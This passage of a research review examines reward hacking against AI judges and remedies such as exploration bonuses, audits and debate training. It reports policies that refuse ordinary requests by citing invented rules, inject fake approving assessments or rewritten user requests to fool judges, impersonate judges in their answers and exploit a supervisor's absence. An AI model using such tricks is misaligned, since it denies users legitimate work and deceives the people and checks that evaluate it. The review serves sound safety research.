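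A KL penalty has worked elsewhere. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to grade GSM8K answers from 1 to 5. The policy quickly hacked the judge without a penalty, but a KL penalty prevented the worst of the hacking. That judge was given the true answer, and the policy could earn full marks by solving the problem, so it lost little reward by staying close to the starting policy. Either difference might explain why Liu and colleagues got a different result.

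### A late rise in both scores

When the training judge was a 4- or 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, its scores again rose almost to the maximum, but this time gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too. The gpt-oss-120b scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer comparing the two judges' scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers of the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. After 1,100 steps, it was refusing ordinary requests. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on the habits of successful people, the policy declined and cited a platform rule that did not exist. It then added text that looked like someone else's assessment of the refusal, praising it and restating the invented rule to fit the request. The policy used this strategy consistently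 across more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

In its written reasoning about the essay, gpt-oss-120b mistook the invented rule for a real one. It concluded that refusing was correct, found nothing adversarial in the answer, and gave it a 9. OpenAI had trained the model to resist this kind of manipulation, in which instructions hidden in a text override the developer's. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt several times, adding rules aimed at this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

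The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard 2.0, which differs from the training setup in its judge, prompts and format. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative writing prompts and o3-mini for the 500 hard prompts, which are mostly on subjects such as programming and mathematics. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, compared with 78.6 percent for GPT-4.1's own answers, but only 39.1 percent on the hard prompts.

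### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

The researchers repeated the experiment with 8-billion-parameter judges that chose the better of two answers. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. A group of eight answers required 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and training took about six times as long, so the researchers tested only the Llama policy.

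The policy hacked the non-reasoning judge again. With the reasoning judge, its results against GPT-4o became very strong, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. On Arena-Hard, it nearly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's best models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
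| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 38.2% |

These scores include the benchmark's correction for length and formatting. Without it, the pairwise policy won 99.2 and 97.2 percent of comparisons, so the correction removed only a small part of its advantage.

This policy did attempt the task, at least in the published example, but it also rewrote the user's request. The user had asked for a program that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a short script, then added a false version of the request with strict formatting rules that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 attributed those rules to the user and marked down o3-mini's answer for breaking them. The policy's script would crash at the first frame because it calls a function that its video library, MoviePy, does not have.

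For the hard prompts, Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. In this case, GPT-4.1's answer followed the invented rules and reproduced the policy's script. Zhou's judge had the same weakness on arithmetic problems.

### Which judges led to high gold scores

Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges in different ways to find out which part of the training mattered. They measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when agreement is perfect.

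| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell through hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | rose to a high level |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | fell through hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | rose, but less on average |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | fell through hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
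| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | fell through hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | worse hacking than at medium effort |

Agreement predicted the outcome poorly. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge succeeded by this measure even though its agreement was lower than that of several judges that failed.

Distilling gpt-oss-120b's reasoning into the judges made a large difference. Judges trained with GRPO to match its scores, but without distillation, also reasoned before scoring, and policies hacked them much as they hacked the non-reasoning judges. An ordinary Qwen3-4B with no special training did little better as a reasoning judge. Its scores for the policies soon rose, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

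The amount of reasoning mattered too. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b reason at low or medium effort and trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the resulting texts. These judges reasoned for an average of 43 and 200 tokens, respectively. Policies reached high training rewards sooner with the low-effort judge and hacked it more severely. That judge had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with 164,000 at high effort, because the researchers kept only cases where the low-effort verdict matched the high-effort one. The medium-effort judge had 165,000, so a lack of data can't explain why it did worse than the high-effort judge.

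Distillation alone was not enough, since policies also hacked the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning too.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential and that more reasoning effort is crucial for training stronger policies. But every row of the table reports a score from gpt-oss-120b, which they had shown to be easy to fool. The same results would appear if distillation copied gpt-oss-120b's blind spots into the smaller judge. A policy that learned to exploit a close copy would also fool the original, whereas exploits of a poor copy would not transfer and the gold score would fall. Without an independent measure of quality, the ablations can't show whether the policies improved or only became better at fooling gpt-oss-120b.

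This uncertainty is greatest for the two Qwen policies. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose under the reasoning judges, but they did not match the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, and the detailed examples of manipulation all come from Llama policies. Some of the Qwen policies' improvement may have been real.

### Does the exploit depend on a shared teacher?

None of the judges had learned from GPT-4.1's reasoning, but the Llama policies fooled it anyway. This is the main evidence that the blind spot doesn't come only from distillation, so choosing a gold standard that had no part in training the judge may not avoid it. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share training data or methods. Gemini 2.5, which Arena-Hard also supports as a judge, would have been a more independent test, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more stable.

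Answers that fool one judge can also fool another, even without distillation. Zhou's policy, trained only on its own model's verdicts, also became better at fooling judges from two other families. Wang tested how this transfer depends on the judge used in training by giving Llama 3.2 3B the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had little effect on Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. A negative value means that Llama accepted fewer of these answers than of the wrong answers from before training. For answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges, the fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, although the figures for the largest judge include some correct answers that the checker had misread.

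So exploits of the stronger judges tended to transfer better. This may be because a weak judge rewards mistakes that most other judges would catch, while a stronger judge rewards only mistakes that are hard to notice. A developer who improves the training judge may therefore also need a better gold standard. But Wang's judges gave one-word verdicts on simple arithmetic, so the result may not apply to judges that reason about open-ended answers.

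The choice of gold standard may also explain why Liu's and Raychev's groups reached opposite conclusions. Liu's gold standard reasoned before scoring and Raychev's did not, and in both studies the judges that worked most like the gold standard appeared to be the most effective for training.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication by early December 2026, and later work still relies on the same model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares ways of using a judge to train policies on open-ended tasks. Its outside grader is again gpt-oss-120b, and one of its two training judges is gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same release. The outside grader scores answers against criteria specific to each question, which might make a blanket refusal less successful, but a blind spot shared by the two models could still go unnoticed.

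A panel of judges from three companies, like that of Mahmoud and colleagues, depends less on any one model, but it would still fail on answers that fool all three judges. Where an answer key exists, as in the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a persuasive refusal can't raise the gold score. For essays and advice, the nearest equivalent is to have people read a sample of the answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the problem.

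### Flaws that short runs miss

If Liu and colleagues had stopped at step 500, they would have seen a modest improvement on both scores and probably no sign of what came later. Many experiments on judge hacking are shorter than 500 steps. Lyu's runs lasted 300 steps and Wang's between 150 and 250. Steps aren't directly comparable, since the number of answers per step varies widely, but a policy that behaves well throughout a short run may not have had enough time to find an exploit.

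Lyu and colleagues found a relation between exposure and onset that makes late discoveries likely. An exploit with a tenth of the exposure should take about ten times as long to emerge, so many rare exploits would not emerge before the end of training in their runs. They also observed takeovers, which means that a policy already hacking its judge can change its behaviour later.

The Llama policy's strategy might have taken even longer to find because it combines a refusal, an invented rule and a favourable assessment. A policy is unlikely to write all three together by chance. The Llama policy could have acquired them one at a time if each raised the score a little. The published example comes from step 1,100, after the rise, so it doesn't show the order in which they appeared.

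In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the timing of hacking on a much larger scale, but they used programming tasks with known loopholes instead of an AI judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters in 325 runs, covering 33 combinations of starting policy, problem order and training settings. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers were hacks.

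The onset varied considerably, even between runs that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset of five more with identical settings, the average error was 24 percent. Some policies that rarely hacked at the start found the loophole during training and soon relied on it, while others with a higher initial rate took longer. A developer therefore can't infer a safe length of training from the initial hacking rate alone. These results don't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who used exposure mainly to compare exploits within one run.

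Deng and colleagues had more success with a simulator that tracks how often the policy gives correct, hacking and other answers to each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger one under eight other combinations of settings. The average error was 11 percent, less than half that of the five real runs. They also used the simulator to find an order of problems that let training continue almost twice as long before hacking took over. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and sampling more answers per problem made it start sooner.

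The simulator needs reference runs in which hacking has already occurred and a detector that recognises it. Neither would have been available for Liu and colleagues' policy, because nobody knew of its strategy beforehand and gpt-oss-120b scored it as excellent work.

Developers usually protect against a policy eventually hacking its judge by stopping training when the gold score falls. With the reasoning judges, however, the gold score rose fastest while the Llama policy was perfecting its refusals, so a developer who relied on that score would have kept training and selected one of the worst checkpoints.

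## Rewarding the policy for exploring

The Llama policy took roughly a thousand training steps to learn to refuse its tasks, using only random sampling to search. Active exploration is meant to shorten such searches by rewarding untried or uncertain answers. This could help the policy find excellent answers that it would hardly ever write by chance, but the same reward might also lead it to rare exploits sooner.

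### Optimism in preference learning

Most of these methods follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if the most favourable possibility consistent with the data were true. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this works because the learner either earns a high reward or, if the favourable view is wrong, gets information that corrects it.

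Many reward functions fit the same preference data about equally well, because they differ only on answers that nobody has compared. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, give the optimistic objective in its simplest form. The learner chooses the reward function r that maximizes

α · max_y r(x, y) − L(r; D)

where x is the prompt, y an answer, L a measure of how badly r fits the data D, and α the strength of the optimism. Suppose two reward functions explain the recorded comparisons equally well, but one gives an untried answer 5 points and the other gives no answer more than 3. The optimistic learner adopts the first, so the policy writes the untried answer and the labeller compares it with another. If the answer loses, the first function no longer fits the data and the learner drops it.

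Xie and colleagues also prove that passive exploration can fail badly. Their example has only two answers and a reference model that almost never gives the better one. The policy trains with DPO on one fresh pair per round, with a KL penalty of strength β. With a probability that does not shrink as β does, every policy in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best achievable objective by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. "Better" here means better according to the labels, so in this worst case a rare exploit that an AI judge ranks highest can go undiscovered for just as long.

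### XPO

Exploratory Preference Optimization, or XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round:

1. The policy writes one answer to a prompt, and the frozen reference model writes another.
2. The labeller picks the better answer, and the pair joins all the earlier ones.
3. The algorithm retrains the policy on all the pairs by minimizing the DPO loss plus α times the summed log-probabilities that the policy gives to the reference model's answers.

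The added term makes the reference model's answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. If the labels favour some of the reference model's answers, the DPO loss raises their probability again.

This is a form of optimism because a DPO policy implies a reward function. For the ideal policy π,

β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V

where V is the best value that any policy can achieve on the prompt, after the KL penalty. If an answer's reward r(y) stays the same and π(y) falls, V must rise. Lowering the probability of ordinary answers therefore amounts to assuming that better ones exist.

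Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as 1/ε², without the exponential dependence on 1/β. The proof assumes, among other things, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some underlying reward. If an AI judge supplies the labels, that reward is the judge's, so the theorem guarantees progress toward whatever the judge prefers, including responses it overrates because of its blind spots.

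Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with and without the bonus. A preference model of the same size supplied the labels.

| Test | Before training | DPO, no bonus | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 30.4 | 28.7 | 29.5 |

Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift scores on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, by 3 to 4 points, so XPO's lead of about 2 points may be due to chance. On GSM8K, the policy without the bonus rose to 77.8 percent after the first round and then lost almost 5 points, while XPO lost less than 1 point. If exploration led the policy to exploit the preference model, this did not show up in its arithmetic scores.

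### SELM

Zhang and colleagues' method, SELM, uses nearly the same bonus. They divided about 61,000 existing preference pairs into three parts, one for each round. In each round, the current model wrote a new answer to each prompt. PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters, then compared that answer with the two already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three formed the training pair. The trained model then became the reference model for the next round.

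SELM raised Zephyr-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.0 to 24.3 percent, and the same procedure without the bonus raised it to 22.2 percent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9 to 34.7 percent with the bonus and to 33.2 percent without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary DPO. On six tests with mostly fixed answers, the averages with and without the bonus differed by half a point or less.

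Zhang and colleagues also varied α, the strength of the optimism. Stronger optimism moved the policy's answers toward higher PairRM scores, but on AlpacaEval they found that a large α "may become overly optimistic and thus not very effective". They interpreted this as a poor balance between exploring and using what the policy has already learned. Judge hacking would produce the same pattern, but they did not check the high-scoring answers for exploits.

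### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the usual theoretical form of the bonus has no effect on the policy. In that form, the bonus for a reward function r is the best value that any policy could achieve under it:

bonus(r) = max_π [expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

This maximum equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. We can write r as β · log(π/π_ref) + c, where π is the ideal policy under r and c is a constant for the prompt. Since π's probabilities sum to 1, the average of π/π_ref over the reference model's answers is 1, and the bonus reduces to c. The learner can increase c by adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to the prompt, which changes neither the comparisons between answers nor the policy.

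Li and colleagues show that replacing this KL divergence with other common penalties makes the bonus counterproductive, because it then pulls the policy back toward the reference model. But their proof doesn't apply to the losses that XPO and SELM use. SELM, for example, subtracts the average reward of the reference model's answers from the bonus, so the constant cancels and leaves the term that lowers those answers' probability.

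Li and colleagues call a bonus optimistic if it raises an answer's probability more when earlier policies wrote that answer less often. Their replacement, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), is a family of formulas that meet this condition. The simplest version for KL-penalized training subtracts the average probability the policy gives to the reference model's answers, and another version adds the average of one divided by each of those probabilities. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected answers so that it does not make the preferred ones less likely.

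They tested the methods on two models and used a reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, to supply the labels. The table gives win rates against the untrained model on held-out prompts.

| Method, with KL penalty | Mistral | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

SELM and XPO each beat passive exploration on one model and lost to it on the other. GEB beat it on both models, by 1 to 3 points. On MATH-500, the Llama policies trained with GEB solved 68.4 to 71.0 percent of the problems, compared with 67.6 percent without a bonus, a difference of at most 17 problems.

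The bonus helped more when good answers were rare and the reward was more reliable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts, using an answer checker instead of a reward model. With 16 attempts per problem, the policy trained without the bonus solved 57.8 percent of OlympiadBench and 23.2 percent of the AIME 2025 problems at least once. With GEB, these figures rose to about 65 and 29 percent. The researchers did not report how often the checker accepted wrong answers.

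### Who judged the results

| Method | Source of the training labels | AI judge of the results | Tests with answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 8B preference model | GPT-4 | GSM8K, MMLU and others |
| SELM | PairRM, 0.4B | GPT-4 | GSM8K, ARC and others |
| GEB, main experiment | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | GPT-4 | MATH-500 |

None of these experiments had a gold standard for the kind of answer the policy was learning to write. GPT-4's verdicts have their own biases, and a policy could get no worse at arithmetic while learning to write essays that a preference model overrates. None of the three studies compares active and passive exploration against the same AI judge and checks the results against a gold standard, so they can't show whether a bonus makes judge hacking more or less likely.

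### Pessimism

Optimism favours answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in their overoptimization curves to such answers. Pessimism instead lowers the reward of an answer when its value is uncertain.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both principles from one formula. They replace the reward model's single score with a distribution of possible rewards, with mean μ and variance σ². If the distribution is normal, the reward to use in training is

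- optimistic: μ + σ²/(2β)
- pessimistic: μ − σ²/(2β)

The pessimistic version comes from imagining an adversary who can replace the believed distribution with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the policy's KL penalty.

Earlier pessimistic methods trained several reward models and combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that their pessimistic formula approaches the average as β becomes very large and the minimum as β approaches zero, and that it gives the third option when the scores are normally distributed. The choice matters when, for example, eight of ten reward models score an answer highly and two flag it. The average remains fairly high, while the minimum equals the lowest score.

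All of these methods depend on a good estimate of the uncertainty. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent of the true variance. The models may also share a flaw that makes them all give a bad answer a high score. The variance is then small, and pessimism offers no protection. Zhou's panels of judges had the same weakness. Hahami and colleagues present only theory.

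### Uncertainty is not error

The variance in these formulas measures uncertainty about the labeller's verdict. Asking the labeller removes that uncertainty but doesn't reveal whether the verdict is right. This distinction matters less when people supply the labels, because their preferences are roughly what the developer wants the model to learn. An AI judge only stands in for those preferences, so a developer can know exactly how it scores an answer without knowing whether the answer is good.

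Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and it has tried the first often and the other two less often. Let β be 0.25, so that the bonus or penalty is twice the variance.

| Answer | True quality | Judge's score | Estimate ± standard deviation | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sound | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.605 | 0.595 |
| Unusual, excellent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 ± 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
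| Confident bluff | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.40 ± 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the policy always writes the answer with the highest reward. An optimistic policy tries the bluff first, and the judge gives it 0.95. This removes the uncertainty about the bluff, and no other answer has an optimistic reward above 0.95, so the policy keeps bluffing even though the bluff is the worst answer, with a true quality of 0.10. With the same bonus and an accurate judge, the bluff would have scored 0.10, and the policy would then have tried the excellent answer, which is the best one, and kept it.

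A pessimistic policy stays with the ordinary answer, so it avoids the bluff but never discovers the excellent answer. It avoids the bluff only while bluffs are rare in the data. If the policy often bluffed before training, the judge's score for bluffs would already be well known, at perhaps 0.95 ± 0.05. The pessimistic reward would be 0.945, and the policy would choose the bluff.

More exploration can sometimes undo an exploit. If the judge gave the bluff only 0.85, the optimistic policy would still settle on it, because the excellent answer's optimistic reward is 0.68. Doubling the bonus would raise that reward to 0.86, so the policy would try the excellent answer, receive 0.90 and keep it. But if the judge gives the bluff 0.95, no amount of exploration helps, because the bluff's actual reward is higher than the excellent answer's.

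Exploration can also repair a reward model if the new labels come from a better source. A reward model trained on human comparisons may overrate some unfamiliar kind of answer. An optimistic policy will soon produce such answers, and people can then rate them lower. In the XPO and SELM experiments, however, a fixed AI model supplied the new labels, so that model's errors would have remained.

### What occasional audits add

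*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no program can tell from the training record alone, however complete, whether a judge has accepted wrong answers. The proofs assume a judge that never changes, accepts every correct answer and also accepts some wrong ones. Two worlds can have the same prompts, policy and judge, but with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. The judge gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same record of answers, rewards and updates.

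Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help identify which ones. For any accepted answer and any method of labelling it from the record, there is a possible world, consistent with all the verdicts, in which the method is wrong at least half the time. No adjustment to training that relies only on the record, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct answers, because an exploit in one world may be a correct answer in another.

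These are worst-case results over every possible standard of correctness. A person who reads the log knows that "{" is not a solution to a mathematics problem, but that knowledge doesn't come from the judge's verdicts. The log-reading agent that Wang and colleagues built to detect hacking also used knowledge from outside the verdicts to recognize suspicious answers.

The share of exploits among accepted answers at the start of training can determine whether accuracy rises or falls. In a simple simulation from the same study, accuracy and reward both rose when that share was 10 percent. At 30 percent, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. An exploration bonus could therefore do harm if it uncovered exploits faster than correct answers, though the simulation did not include such a bonus.

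An audit establishes whether an accepted answer is correct. The researchers used audits to compute an update that makes the known exploits less likely, then removed the part of it that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate rises. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an exploit, any probability the remaining update takes from exploits must go to correct answers. This shift is guaranteed only if the audits cover the exploits the policy writes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the judge's reward for them.

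They tested this by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the final policy's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2 percent.

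The task had a single planted exploit, which the policy already used often, so even a few audits would have found it. Random audits would seldom catch a rare exploit. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers is also a lot of work. One of Lyu and colleagues' small runs produced 76,800 answers, and if the judge accepted half of them, a developer would have to check 9,600.

### Temperature, entropy and prompts

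A developer can also change how widely a policy explores without adding a bonus for uncertainty. A higher sampling temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. The developer can also prompt the model to consider alternatives.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these settings with simulated rule systems. The researchers rebuilt 32 real regulations as they were before lawmakers or companies closed known loopholes, and added 40 environments with planted loopholes. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and wrote a plan to score as many points as possible. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions and calculated the result. Whenever the policy found a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against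 it, so repeating the exploit earned nothing.

The main measure, recall, is the share of known loopholes that the policy found. With 60 plans per regulation, the trained policy found 61 percent, while sampling from the untrained model found 54 percent. In the 20 environments set in fictional worlds, the trained policy's recall was lower, at 52 percent against 61 percent for sampling. When training was extended from 10 to 100 rounds on five regulations, the policy kept finding new loopholes, although its scores mostly peaked early.

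The experiments varied the exploration settings on three regulations, which covered insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. The default was a temperature of 1.0 with no KL penalty.

| Setting | Values tried | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73, 0.67, 0.73 |
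| Entropy term | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.67 |

Recall rose with temperature, which supports the claim that more exploration finds more flaws, while the KL and entropy terms had no consistent effect. But the results are noisy. For the insider trading rule, recall was 0.3 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.6 at 0.5, and 0.3 again at 0.7. Also, the flaws were in the rules, not in an AI judge's assessment of quality.

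Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tried to use exploration to prevent hacking. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games. Each game had a visible reward, which the policy optimized, and a hidden reward, which measured the intended behaviour. Fixed rules determined both. In one game, Absent Supervisor, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. In another, Boat Race, a boat is supposed to complete laps but can collect points by moving back and forth over one square.

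The policies learned both exploits. In Absent Supervisor, prompting the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two did not help either. A small entropy bonus (0.01) did not affect the exploits, and a larger one (0.1) made the output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploitation to too little exploration, because the policies found the exploit at once and never tried the intended behaviour. Their results suggest that trying it might not have been enough. In Boat Race, the larger policies earned about 22 visible points by moving back and forth, while an untrained 235-billion-parameter model that completed laps earned only slightly more, 24. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more visible reward when the supervisor is away, so training would still favour it even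 if the policy had tried both routes.

Exploration was more clearly the problem in Island Navigation, where the visible reward matched the intended goal. The smaller policies went straight into the water, which ended the game early and lost fewer points than wandering around. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, and the 14-billion-parameter model learned to do so in one run.

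## Training an opponent to expose the judge's errors

A developer can also defend against exploitation by searching for the judge's errors. In debate training, a critic argues against each answer before the judge gives its verdict, and earns reward when the judge rejects the answer. Because the critic's reward also comes from the judge, the critic may learn to exploit the judge too. With other methods, the developer can look for blind spots before training the policy, then retrain the judge or filter its scores.

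### How debate training works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. They hoped that a judge too weak to evaluate an answer alone could still evaluate it after a strong opponent had pointed out the flaws. Debate might therefore help when the judge can't solve the problem itself, which is when the commit-first remedy fails. In an early success, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that trained debaters made a judge more accurate on reading comprehension questions. But the researchers assigned the debaters their answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves the answers a policy chooses to give.

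Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this in 2026. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run. Each debate had three steps:

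1. The policy, acting as the solver, wrote a solution.
2. The same policy, given a different prompt, acted as the critic. It read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.

If r is the share of votes in the solver's favour, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A bluff that would have fooled a judge without a critic gets a lower reward if the critic can expose it, and the critic gets better at exposing bluffs as training continues.

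The critic's reward depends only on rejections, so training produced the same combative critic whether the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic's combativeness is tolerable because, after training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that even lying by the critic is acceptable, provided that the pressure it creates makes the solver's answers correct.

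### A judge that stays accurate

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answer key:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0.

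Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 650 of them and 100 of the 300 wrong ones. It is right 85 percent of the time, and its MCC is 0.63. If the policy then learns to write more persuasive mistakes, the judge might accept 690 correct solutions and 270 wrong ones. It would still be right 72 percent of the time, but its MCC would be only 0.20. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

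Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when the answer key supplied the reward. Debate thus recovered about 45 percent of the gap:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) ≈ 0.45

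Peak accuracy differs by only about two percentage points, based on four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the upper reference point comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't reliably pick the best checkpoint from a run that later deteriorates.

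Reading the transcripts confirmed that the baseline policy was hacking. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, much as Liu and colleagues' Llama policy had added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver in the debates did not develop these behaviours, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

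The judge also seems to have had similar weaknesses across problems. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The policy trained with the judge showed a smaller gap. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics. If so, a trick that a policy learns on a few prompts where the judge is easy to fool could work on many other prompts.

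### Is it the debate or the slower training?

Some of the stability may have come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that learns more slowly should take longer to hack its judge, and might reach a higher peak first. The researchers do not report a baseline slowed in the same way.

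Their experiments with a weaker judge suggest that slower learning is not the whole explanation. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC fell fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and slowest when the solver could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as under the normal judge with a single critique. The lower learning rate can't easily explain the difference between the two debate formats, since both trained two players. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference, probably because one critique was enough to keep the judge accurate.

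Other ways of helping the judge failed. When the researchers asked the judge to choose between two solutions, the policy hacked it faster. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the policy still hacked the judge. In preliminary tests, using critics with frozen weights worked no better than using no critic.

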